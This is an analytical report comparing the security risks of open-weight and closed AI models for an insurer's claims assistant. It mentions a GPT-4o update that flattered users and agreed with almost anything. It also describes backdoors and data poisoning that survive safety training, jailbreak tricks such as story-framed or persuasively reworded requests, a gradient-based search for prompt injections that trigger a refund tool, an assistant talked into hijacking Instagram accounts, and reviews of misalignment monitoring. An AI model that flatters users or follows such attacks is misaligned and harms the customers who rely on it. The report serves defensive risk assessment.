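Nobody knows what share of model files have been tampered with. If it were one in 1,000, fewer than 1% of the files flagged by the statistical detector would have been tampered with. With GPT-6 Astra's error rates, the figure would be about 7%. An insurer checking one model can accept these odds because it can choose another file if the first is flagged. But a repository that blocked every flagged file would mostly block files from honest developers.

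Microsoft had released another scanner in February 2026, aimed at backdoors added through training. It looks for signs that a model has memorised its poisoned examples and for unusual patterns in the model's attention to its input. It does not repair backdoors, so a company that gets a positive result will usually have to discard the model, according to AI News. Retraining is not a reliable fix, since several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors in Anthropic's research.

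Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, concedes that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires the original weights. Even comparing a model with the original can only show that nobody has tampered with it since its release.

### Containing a bad model

A backdoor might get past every check, so the insurer also has to limit the damage it could do. The refund cap and the narrow policy lookup that protect against prompt injection work just as well against a backdoor.

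Coding agents need further safeguards. Pogorelec lists Microsoft's advice to run agent-written code in an isolated environment, restrict outgoing network traffic, and require a person's approval before agents run commands or change permissions. Blocking outgoing traffic is especially useful because many of the demonstrated commands either fetch a program from the attacker's server or send credentials to it. However, programmers often need agents to download packages. A company can limit downloads to approved sources, but the poisoned Microsoft releases came from PyPI, the standard public library of Python packages, which would probably have been approved.

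### The same risk at a closed provider

Someone could also alter the weights of a closed model. Microsoft warns that an attacker could gain access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, including for models a company develops itself. Zeng and colleagues add that a dishonest employee could edit the weights before release. A tampered software library, like the one behind the May 2026 intrusion at OpenAI, could also give an attacker access.

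Poisoned data is a problem for every developer that trains on text from the web, including those that keep their weights secret, because anyone can publish a web page. In a 2026 study by Hu and others, cited by Zeng and colleagues, poisoned data in the initial training gave agents a backdoor for running commands, which survived later training on clean data.

A closed provider is better placed than most of its customers to find tampering or a hidden backdoor. It has the training data, every earlier version of the weights and a security team, so it can make the comparisons Microsoft recommends. It also has a strong reason to check, because one tampered model could affect all of its customers at once. But customers can't see whether the provider makes these checks, and they can't make them themselves. Microsoft's February scanner, for example, needs the weights, so it can't be used on a model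 that a company reaches only through an online service, according to AI News.

For the insurer, the source of an open-weight model probably matters more than its openness. A signed original from a well-known developer carries much the same risk of poisoned data and dishonest insiders as a closed model, plus the risk that someone alters the insurer's copy. A stranger's merged or compressed version adds a risk that a closed model's customer never faces. The insurer can avoid that risk by not using such versions, but it would then have to compress the model itself or buy larger machines.

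When the insurer rents a model from an outside host, it can download and inspect the public weights, but it can't easily tell whether the host is running those weights, a compressed copy or someone else's version. It should ask the host which file it runs, who compressed it and whether the host checks the signature when loading it, and have the answers written into the contract.

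## Patching speed, version control and continued access

A signature check tells the insurer who published a model, but people go on finding flaws in models and inference servers long after a company has installed them. The time for which such a flaw endangers customers is

time to discover it + time to repair it + time to deploy the repair

Discovery here means that someone who can fix the flaw has learned of it, which may be well after attackers do. Deployment means installing the repair in the copy that customers use. A closed provider handles discovery, repair and deployment. If the insurer hosts its own model, outsiders usually find the flaw and often write the repair, but only the insurer can install it.

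| | Closed service | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Provider changes a filter once, for all customers | Deployer changes its own filter, or installs and retests a new model |
| Bad model update | Provider withdraws it for everyone; a customer can wait or choose another version | Deployer reloads the previous file |
| Flaw in the inference server | Provider updates its servers | Deployer has to hear of the fix, test it and install it |

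Discovering a flaw can be the slowest part of fixing it. In May 2026, attackers took over well-known Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support assistant to link a new email address and reset the password. The method had reportedly circulated on Telegram since March (F5 Labs, 2026). Meta fixed the flaw on the evening of 1 June, the day two news outlets described the method. Because Meta ran the assistant itself, it could fix the flaw for everyone at once, but by then attackers had apparently known the method for at least two months.

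### Repairing a jailbreak

If a new trick gets the insurer's assistant to write abuse, the provider of a closed model can train its filter to recognise the trick and switch on the new version for every customer. The insurer has nothing to install. Anthropic did this with the method that Amazon's researchers used against Fable 5, and had a new classifier ready by 30 June 2026, 18 days after the US government acted on Amazon's report. Those 18 days are a poor guide to normal repair times, because the model was offline and Anthropic had every reason to hurry.

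The developer of an open-weight model can't do the same for copies that people have already downloaded. Each deployer can attach a classifier to its own copy, though nobody can attach one to every copy. F5 Labs' *Adversarial Tales* (2026) therefore overstates the problem when it says that no classifier can be attached after download. The insurer might even be quicker than a provider if it already runs a filter that works from a written policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard. It can add a sentence about the new trick to the policy and check the effect on legitimate claims the same day.

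Replacing the model takes longer because the insurer has to wait for the developer to release a better version, repeat any fine-tuning and rerun all its tests. Every other company using the model has to do the same work, and some won't do it.

There appears to be no published comparison of how long closed providers and self-hosting companies take to stop the same jailbreak. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a hypothetical provider that trains its model every 24 hours to resist newly found jailbreaks, so that an attacker gets only a few answers from each one. No provider has published repair times that would show whether any comes close to this. Anthropic has set up a bug bounty for jailbreaks of Fable 5 and a team to watch for reports around the clock. It promises to begin work immediately on the most severe confirmed cases, such as a jailbreak that someone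 is using to attack a power grid, but gives no deadline for the rest.

*For Research Purpose Only* (2026) comes closest to a before-and-after test. After disclosing a jailbreak method called JARC, the researchers tried it on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than those in their main experiment. JARC worked much less often but still succeeded sometimes. OpenAI may have blocked the method specifically or trained a model that is generally more resistant.

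Blocking a particular prompt doesn't remove the weakness behind it. The safety organisation FAR.AI built its tests from 67 jailbreak techniques, most of them public. It rewrote the prompts because providers patch the exact wording of well-known attacks, while the underlying trick tends to keep working (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026, *AI Security Leaderboard*). It then looked for combinations of techniques that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one dangerous field, such as explosives or hacking.

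In July 2026, Timm and colleagues found no such combination for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. A random search found 63 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $58 and $278 each. All four models are closed, so each provider could have changed its filters for every customer at once, but that ability helps customers little if the provider doesn't use it. Timm and colleagues write that publicly described methods, which other developers already use, would have prevented these failures.

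### When an update makes things worse

Central control also lets a provider spread a mistake to every user. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and users soon complained that the model flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI said its tests before release had looked good. OpenAI took about three days to discover the problem and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The repair was simple because it still had the previous version. An insurance assistant with the same fault could have spent three days agreeing with customers who wrongly believed their policies covered their losses.

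A newer version may also be worse in ways that are harder to notice. The Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence attacked three Anthropic models with the same 7,826 harmful requests, using two methods for each. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports that the attacks succeeded 5.76% of the time against Opus 4.8, 2.72% against Fable 5 and 8.19% against its successor, Fable 5.1. Most of the difference between the two Fable models came from requests reworded to be persuasive, which succeeded 0.42% of the time against Fable 5 and 7.63% against Fable 5.1.

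The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a newer model wrote the attacks on Fable 5.1 and may have written better ones. But it would be unwise to assume that the upgrade improved everything. Fable 5.1 did very well against prompt injection in Anthropic's own tests, and a customer who saw only those results would have expected a model that was safer in every way. Timm and colleagues found similarly mixed results for xAI's models. Expert testers found ten combinations that worked for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did no better in the other four fields.

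Some changes come without an announcement. The day after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the company had covertly limited how well the model could help with AI research, and had reversed the policy after researchers and developers complained. An insurer would probably never have run into that limit. It might well notice if a provider quietly changed how the model reads policy exclusions, but only if it kept testing.

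A customer can avoid some surprises by pinning a version, which means asking for a dated release instead of a general name that the provider may redirect to a newer model. But F5's *The authority trap* (2026) warns that providers can still alter system prompts and filters without changing the name customers see. For example, Fable 5 returned in July under the same name with a filter that blocked harmless coding requests more often.

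An insurer that pins a closed model to one version can use that version only until the provider retires it. It then has to move to another model on the provider's schedule, and it may have to rewrite its system prompt and repeat its tests during its busiest month. If it hosts an open-weight model instead, it can put off the move for as long as it likes, though this also makes it easy to keep a model that has become unsafe.

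### Scores that change from month to month

F5 Labs retests many models every month with its security index, on which 100 is the best score. It found that results "varied significantly by model, version, and month". In July 2026, the latest flagship models scored from 16.25 (Grok 4.3) to 93.08 (Claude Sonnet 5). Versions from the same developer can differ almost as much. In April's results, Grok-3 scored 17.94 and Grok 4.20 with reasoning off scored 89.61.

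The table shows some changes over time, taken from the reports for April (F5 Labs, 2026), May (F5 Labs, *The Small Model Cliff*, 2026), June and July, and from F5 Labs' later article on Chinese open-weight models.

| Model | Weights | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open | 91.03 (May) | 31 (July) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Open | 88.06 (May) | 53 (July) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Open | 92.37 (May) | 81.13 (July) |
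| MiniMax-M2.5 | Open | 86.44 (April) | 57.09 (May) |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning off | Closed | 89.61 (April) | 51.95 (June) |
| GPT-5 | Closed | Low to mid 50s (February) | Mid to high 80s (April) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 91.62 (June) | 89.67 (July) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 93.63 (June) | 92.54 (July) |

F5 Labs attributes some of the score changes to providers that update a model without renaming it. This can't explain the results for Qwen3.5, whose weights anyone can download and keep. If F5 Labs tested the same weights both times, the 122B model's 60-point fall must have come from the test or from the way F5 Labs or a host ran the model.

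The test changed. F5's library of attacks grows by more than 10,000 prompts a month, according to its *Introducing the CASI Leaderboard*, and F5 Labs also added a new type of attack each month from May to July. July's addition hides a harmful procedure in a short story and asks the model to analyse the plot. It succeeded 91% of the time against Qwen models and 47.5% of the time against Anthropic's, which may partly explain why the Qwen scores fell so much further.

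GPT-5's rise is better evidence of a change by the provider, since new attacks would normally lower a score. F5 Labs thinks OpenAI probably improved its filters rather than retraining the model. If so, customers gained about 30 points without doing anything. The May report listed GPT-5 among the volatile models because its score had moved by 29.9 points since February, but most of that movement seems to come from the same improvement.

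Grok 4.20's score is harder to interpret. In April, F5 Labs warned that xAI had previously changed system prompts without notice and might reverse whatever had produced the high score. The score fell by 38 points over the next two months, but the new attacks may also have caused that drop.

For someone running an open-weight model, the main drawback of fixed weights is that the model's protection stays the same while attackers learn new methods, as the Qwen figures show. An insurer that approved the 122B model in May because of its score of 91 would have needed a new filter or a new model by July.

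Very small differences in score mean little in either direction. The five leading models in a late-year snapshot from F5 Labs' *threat research* (2026) are all closed, with scores between 93.34 and 94.90. Opus 4.8's score changed by more than that entire range between June and July.

### Updating the inference server

A flaw in server software usually has a fix before the public hears about it, and the delay comes from installing that fix. On 2 February 2026, researchers disclosed a critical flaw in vLLM that let an outsider run code on the server. The US government's vulnerability database (NVD's *CVE-2026-22778*) lists version 0.14.1 as the fix. Orca Security knew of no confirmed attacks at the time but noted that a detailed technical description was already available. Attackers could therefore study the flaw while deployers were still testing the update.

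Another serious vLLM flaw entered the database twenty weeks later, on 22 June, and NVD's *CVE-2026-41523* (2026) lists it as fixed in version 0.22.0. An insurer that had updated promptly in February had to update again. It could have waited a little longer this time if it loaded only one model and had checked that model's signature, because the attack required the server to load a malicious model.

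Ollama's memory flaw shows why it is risky to wait for security warnings, because its fix came out without a security label. *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that the fix appeared on 25 February 2026 and that the researchers published the flaw on 5 May. A company that routinely installed every update was protected 69 days before the announcement, while one that installed only labelled security fixes was still vulnerable when instructions for the attack became public. ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* also advised operators to check whether data had already leaked, which an update can't undo.

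The best measurements of how quickly operators update also concern Ollama. In *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for publicly reachable Ollama servers during the year ending in February 2026. For each of five security fixes, they listed the servers running an older version on a starting date and checked them again at the end. Only 0.43% to 2.90% had updated, and another 30% to 65% had disappeared.

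Some operators may have updated by setting up a new server at a different address, which the scan would count as a disappearance. But even if the highest figures for updates and disappearances came from the same group, only about 8% of the servers still visible would have updated. The overall share of servers running old versions did fall for most of the fixes, in one case from 55% to 24% in seven months. Most of that fall came from old servers going offline and new ones starting up with newer software.

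One serious flaw from 2024 became slightly more common, rising from 7.88% to 9.27% of the servers with a readable version. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) gives a similar figure, roughly 1,000 of 12,269. Some of these servers may be decoys that security researchers run to study attackers, since the most common version in the scan was the last release with that flaw.

These servers are open to the whole internet, usually with no password, so their operators are probably more careless than most. Xu and colleagues warn against applying the results to vLLM, and there seems to be no similar scan of it. There is also no public record of how quickly closed providers update their own inference servers. The known repair times at closed services are for other kinds of flaw, and they range from about 14 hours for OpenAI's sign-in system to about four months for Microsoft's Copilot.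 OpenAI fixed another flaw, in its research agent, in mid-December 2025, but customers couldn't read about it until 8 January (F5 Labs, 2026). The evidence shows that many people who run their own servers hardly patch them at all. Customers of a closed service can't make that mistake with the inference server, because the provider runs it, but the evidence doesn't show that closed providers patch faster on average.

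Companies that self-host can get some help from their cloud and hosting providers. Ten of these providers accounted for 47% of the observations in the scan. They could warn customers with outdated servers, or stop offering ready-made installations that are open to the internet.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Losing a model suddenly is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Customers with urgent claims may get no answer, and a company under pressure may deploy an untested replacement.

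On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US government ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company couldn't check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter gave no details of the security concern behind the order. The government didn't publish the order either, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls” Directive*.

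It was 10:21 on Friday night in Britain, so an insurer whose assistant depended on Fable 5 would have had the weekend to find an alternative. It could have switched to Opus 4.8, since Anthropic's other models stayed available, but in hacking tests an automated attacker had got past Opus 4.8's safeguards about ten times as often as Fable 5's. The insurer would also have had to check that its system prompt and refund tool still worked. Probably few companies were in this position, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. If the order had come six months later, it would probably have disrupted many more.

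The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Customers with contracts through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft had also lost the model, and they waited a little longer to get it back. Bove (2026) called the settlement a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

The government could not have disabled an open-weight model this way, because copies would have stayed on thousands of machines. Anthropic found that the open-weight Kimi K2.7, among other models, could write the same exploit code as Fable 5. The order therefore ended customers' access to a closed model while an open one that could write the same code remained available to anyone.

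### How a company can lose an open-weight model

Having the file doesn't guarantee that a company can keep using it safely. The developer may stop releasing new versions, or make its next model closed, as Meta did with Muse Spark. The old model will still run, but it may have no replacement trained to resist newer attacks. The insurer must also keep updating the inference server, and a later version may stop supporting the old model. The insurer would then have to choose between a model it trusts and a server with the latest security fixes.

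Licence changes are usually less urgent. A developer can put stricter terms on its next model, but a standard licence such as Apache 2.0 doesn't let it take back the rights to a model it has already released. Custom licences may allow termination in some circumstances, so the insurer's lawyers should read the termination clause before the company builds on the model.

Political limits could have a quicker effect, especially since many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. F5 Labs notes that a model's country of origin can matter for regulatory compliance, regardless of how well it resists attacks. If a regulator or a large corporate client ruled out Chinese models, the insurer would have to stop using the model even though the file still worked on its servers. An order to an outside host could end access overnight. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced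 AI Models* (2026) points out that the June controls covered providing access to a model as well as the model itself, which left cloud companies unsure of their position.

If the law allowed, an insurer with the file could at least move it from that host to one in another country or to its own machines. To do so in a weekend, it would need hardware already arranged and recent test results. The same preparation would help a customer of a closed model, who could keep an open-weight model ready in case the provider's service disappeared.

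## What a buyer can check: weights, logs and outside audits

Suppose a customer complains that the insurer's assistant promised a payout for a flooded cellar, which the claims staff later refused. An auditor can check the application's logs for what the assistant read and wrote that day, and can rerun the conversation to see whether it makes the same promise again. The model's internal workings may help explain why it made the promise, and its training history may reveal where the mistake came from. The table shows how much of this evidence each arrangement supplies.

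| | Closed model | Open-weight model at an outside host | Self-hosted open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application logs | Deployer's own | Deployer's own | Deployer's own, plus the inference server's |
| Repeatable outputs | Approximately, while the provider keeps the same version, filters and settings | On a downloaded copy, which may differ from the host's | Yes, if the deployer keeps the file, server software and settings |
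| Internal workings | No, unless the provider grants special access | On a downloaded copy | Yes |
| Training history | Whatever the developer discloses | Whatever the developer discloses | Whatever the developer discloses |

The logs matter most for this complaint, and the insurer can keep them with any model. They must include the system prompt, the policy passages the assistant looked up, and the result of every tool call. If the insurer saved only the chat, the auditor can't tell whether the model misread the flood exclusion or never received it.

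Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. A business that hosts its own model can log the full reasoning, while some closed providers return only a summary. But this text is weak evidence of why a model did something. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how they reached them.

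### Running the same claim twice

A model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same claim can get different answers. An auditor with the weights can repeat a run exactly by fixing the random choices and using the same model file, software, processors and settings, usually on a server with no other traffic. These conditions matter because the server adds up long lists of numbers, and adding them in a different order can change the rounding and therefore the answer. The order can depend on how many other requests the server is handling.

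Exact reruns are most useful for detecting small effects. Suppose the insurer wants to know whether the assistant treats claimants differently because of their names. The insurer sends 1,000 pairs of claims that are identical apart from the name, and the decisions differ in 3% of them. To see how much of this is chance, it sends another 1,000 pairs of identical claims, and the decisions differ in 2% of those. The gap is one percentage point, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points, so the test can't show whether the names had an effect.

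An auditor can change only the name on a claim and see whether the decision changes. On a self-hosted model with the randomness fixed, identical claims always get identical decisions, so any difference must come from the name change. The auditor would still have to check whether the changed decisions consistently hurt one group, because any small edit can change the decision on a borderline claim.

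A company that uses an open-weight model through an outside host can download the same weights, run its own copy, and send a few hundred prompts to both. If the host's copy does much worse, the host may be running a compressed version. A customer of a closed model can't run this test because it has no reference copy.

### What an auditor can do with the weights

Having the weights allows an auditor to calculate gradients, which show how a small change to the input would affect the output. To look for prompt injections, the auditor inserts a string of placeholder words in an invoice and calculates

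loss = −log p(refund call | invoice)

where p is the probability that the model responds to the invoice by calling the refund tool. The lower the loss, the more likely the refund. The gradient estimates how the loss would change if a different word replaced each placeholder. A program tries the most promising replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats this many times.

An auditor who can only send messages usually sees only whether the refund call appeared. With the weights, the auditor can also see that the call's probability has risen from one in a million to one in a hundred, which means the search is working. According to Casper and colleagues, searches that use the weights are more efficient and find failures that other methods would probably miss, including those triggered by strings that look like gibberish to a person.

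A customer of a closed model can get some of the benefit of having its weights by developing an attack on an open-weight model and trying it on the closed one. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 were first developed on open-weight models.

Auditors can also examine the numbers a model computes internally as it runs. Casper and colleagues give the example of testing whether a model panders to users' politics. If a classifier couldn't tell from those numbers whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than a set of answers that show none.

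This test is less promising for the insurer's question about names. A capable model's internal values almost certainly contain some information about a name's likely origin, and a classifier would detect it whether or not it affected the decision. Cao and colleagues found the same limit, since their tuned models still distinguished harmful requests internally but answered them. The auditor would have to alter the internal values and see whether the decision changed, which would be a research project for most insurers. The paired claims measure unequal treatment directly.

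Weight access also lets an auditor search for backdoors, or fine-tune a spare copy to see what it would do with weaker refusals.

### Training data stays hidden

Developers train large models on trillions of words, and nobody can recover all of that text from the weights. An auditor can extract some memorised passages, or test whether a model predicts a particular document unusually well, which suggests the document was in the training data, but neither method produces a list of sources. The insurer therefore can't find out whether its model learned from out-of-date policies, or whether the developer trained it on the prompts in a public jailbreak test.

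Nearly all well-known open-weight models have this problem. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided the account of training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Exceptions outside that group include Ai2's Olmo. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released its model's data and training code along with the weights.

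### Whether sending messages is enough

Casper and colleagues use the term black-box access for audits in which the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. They argue that this isn't enough for a rigorous audit:

- There are far too many possible inputs to try, so the result depends heavily on which ones the auditor chooses.
- A developer that knows the test questions can correct those answers and leave the underlying flaw in place.
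- The auditor can't test the filters separately from the model.
- Finding a failure proves that it exists, but finding none doesn't prove that the model is safe.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that auditors who need to examine a model closely should have white-box access, which means they can see its weights, gradients and the values computed inside the model, and can fine-tune it. It also calls for outside-the-box access, which covers the code, documentation, training data and results of the developer's own tests. Downloading an open-weight model gives an auditor white-box access but very little outside-the-box access.

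The argument is convincing for its main subject, audits of powerful models that governments might rely on, but an insurer's auditor has a narrower job. The refund limit and the restricted policy lookup reduce the damage the model can do. Both are in the insurer's own software, which the auditor can read line by line even if the model is closed.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) also treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, but notes that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. This matters to a business because an auditor who examined only the weights would miss the system prompt, the filters and the tools. In the flooded cellar example, sending the assistant 500 questions about exclusions and checking its answers against the policy would probably reveal more than studying its internal values.

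Casper and colleagues' point about filters applies to the insurer, which can't switch off a closed provider's filters to see how much harm would result if they failed.

Companies that have a model's weights don't necessarily use them in audits. UNICC's document assistant runs on an open-weight model, but its published safety evaluation relied on requests and questions that the researchers could also send to the GPT-5 version. Most published experiments that examine a model's internal values or alter its weights come from universities, Microsoft and security companies, not from businesses that run applications. Some deployers may do this work privately, but it requires specialists, and few insurers employ them.

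### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

What a buyer can learn about a model's training depends on what its developer chooses to disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about topics such as training data, risk tests and usage policies. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, although the 2025 edition changed many of the questions and added new companies.

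| Developers | Model scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, AI21 Labs | Open | 81 |
| DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | Open | 30 |
| Writer | Closed | Low 70s |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI | Closed | About 40 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | Closed | 15 |

IBM had the highest score, 95, and AI21 Labs had 66, while xAI and Midjourney tied for the lowest at 14. The five open-weight developers averaged about 50 and the eight closed ones about 35, but that lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21. The other three open-weight developers, whose models are much more widely used, averaged less than the closed developers. Publishing the weights also earns a point, since it is one of the 100 questions.

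The type of customer a developer serves predicts its transparency score better than whether its weights are open. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21, all sell mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the four business-focused developers earned about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing how they built their models, including the data and computing power they used. Business customers may ask for this information before they buy, but four companies are too few to be sure.

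Some companies may have scored low because they put little effort into the paperwork. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, seven companies submitted their own reports, and the team compiled reports for the other six, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic. Companies that wrote their own reports tended to score considerably higher.

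The index measures disclosure, not safety, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't show that its model resists attacks. It also covers older models, such as Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3. But it found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to evaluate its model, which matters for any buyer who relies on benchmarks.

### System cards and certificates

Closed providers offer some substitutes for direct inspection. A system card can contain test results that the insurer couldn't afford to produce, such as the injection figures for Fable 5.1, but the developer decides which tests to run and what to publish. Open-weight developers can publish system cards too, and anyone with the weights can rerun the tests that don't depend on private material.

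Security certificates cover the company that runs the servers. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's security controls, and the more demanding version also tests whether those controls worked over a period of months. ISO 27001 is a standard for managing information security, and ISO 42001 is a similar standard for managing AI. A company can hire an outside body to certify that it meets either standard.

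Such documents are useful evidence of who can open a doctor's report and how the provider handles a break-in, but they don't test whether a model follows an instruction hidden in an invoice. An outside host can hold the same certificates for servers that run open-weight models. An insurer that hosts its own model has to include the new server in its existing security audits.

Some system cards also include tests by outsiders. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, using five tasks and 10 business days of API access. METR was judging how much the model might speed up AI research. It did not assess particular alignment properties, which concern whether a model pursues its developer's intended aims. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

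### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic also publishes reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR has reviewed parts of them. The most relevant review for a buyer is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026), which examines whether models with unintended aims might cause catastrophic harm.

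Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. Their main reason was the models' still limited capabilities, rather than the quality of Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR's review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments. The internal version included examples that the public one left out. These led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a customer would conclude from the public report alone.

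METR's other reviews also accepted Anthropic's conclusion while criticising parts of its case. METR (2026) examined the February report's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion because of evidence outside the report, including its own tests, but would probably have disagreed if it had only had the report's evidence. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

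Access has since improved. Anthropic shared a private version of its risk report and extensive other non-public data with METR for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). METR again judged catastrophic risk to be low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In a separate exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

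These reviews are only partly relevant to the insurer's assistant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is about catastrophic harm, which Anthropic considers less likely to come from customers' use of the models than from its own. The report focuses on Mythos 5 and an internal model that the insurer can't rent. A model with no hidden aims could still misread a flood exclusion, and METR wasn't checking for that.

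The October review gives the insurer a reason to keep strict limits on a closed model's tools and not to treat its good behaviour as proven, but no reason to prefer an open-weight model whose developer has published no comparable risk report. A developer can also submit to outside review and still publish the weights, as OpenAI did when METR reviewed its methods for assessing the open-weight gpt-oss.

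Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors can't cleanly verify companies' claims about losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. The insurer's questions are much easier to answer, because an auditor can count wrong statements about cover or check whether any refund above the limit went through.

### Duties under the law

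The EU AI Act, which can apply to the insurer if it has customers in the European Union, puts duties on developers of general-purpose models. A company that modifies such a model can take on some of these duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, this generally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate how much computing power the original took, it uses a fixed threshold. For models outside the Act's most powerful class, this is about 3.3 × 10²² calculations.

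Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near this. A common estimate of the calculations needed for training is

6 × number of weights × number of tokens

where tokens are the words and parts of words that a model reads. If the insurer trained all of Qwen3.6-27B's weights on 10,000 letters of 500 tokens each and went through them three times, it would need about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations, roughly one fourteen-thousandth of the threshold.

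The Act also exempts some open-source models from a documentation rule, which may leave a buyer with less information. Developers normally have to provide documentation on what their models can and can't do to businesses that build on them. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence is exempt, unless the model is in the most powerful class. It still has to publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. A licence such as Apache 2.0 can qualify, but one that restricts who may use the model does not.

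The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems depend mainly on what an application does. They cover AI that assesses risk or sets prices for life and health insurance, whether the model is open-weight or closed. An assistant that only answers questions about home insurance claims wouldn't fall into that category.

US banking rules offer less guidance on such assistants. In April 2026, regulators replaced the model risk guidance that banks had followed since 2011, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). American Banker reports that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, and is aimed at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance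 could therefore cover a large bank's credit-scoring model, but it would not cover the bank's chatbot, whether the chatbot used an open-weight or closed model.

In December 2023, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which represents US state regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI that many states have since issued. The bulletin calls for insurers to vet AI from outside companies and, where possible, to obtain audit rights or independent audit reports. An insurer that downloads a model from a public repository usually has no contract that entitles it to either, so it has to produce more of the evidence itself.

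## What companies choose, and what incident records can tell them

Open-weight models' share of the tokens processed through Vercel's AI gateway rose from 7% in December 2025 to 56% by August 2026, according to *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026). Vercel hosts web applications, and its gateway sends an application's requests to whichever model the application's developers choose, so Vercel can count how much text each model handles.

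In June, open-weight models processed 29% of the tokens on Vercel's AI gateway, and DeepSeek's models alone processed 22.6%, according to Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026). But Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of the gateway's enterprise customers ran any open-weight model in production that month. A few heavy users can therefore change the token share substantially, so it doesn't measure the share of businesses that use open-weight models.

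Companies also use cheap models for bulk work. Kitson (2026) reports in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* that open-weight models accounted for only 14% of spending on the gateway in August. So an open-weight token cost about an eighth as much as a closed one, on average. The gateway also attracts developers who want to switch between models, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or host their own models.

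### Other measures of use

Databricks, which sells data software to large companies, runs a gateway used by more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Blake (2026) reports in *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* that the open-weight share of the gateway's tokens rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November. Databricks calculates this split only for models it hosts, so it leaves out requests that customers send through the gateway to outside providers. This omission may raise the open-weight share.

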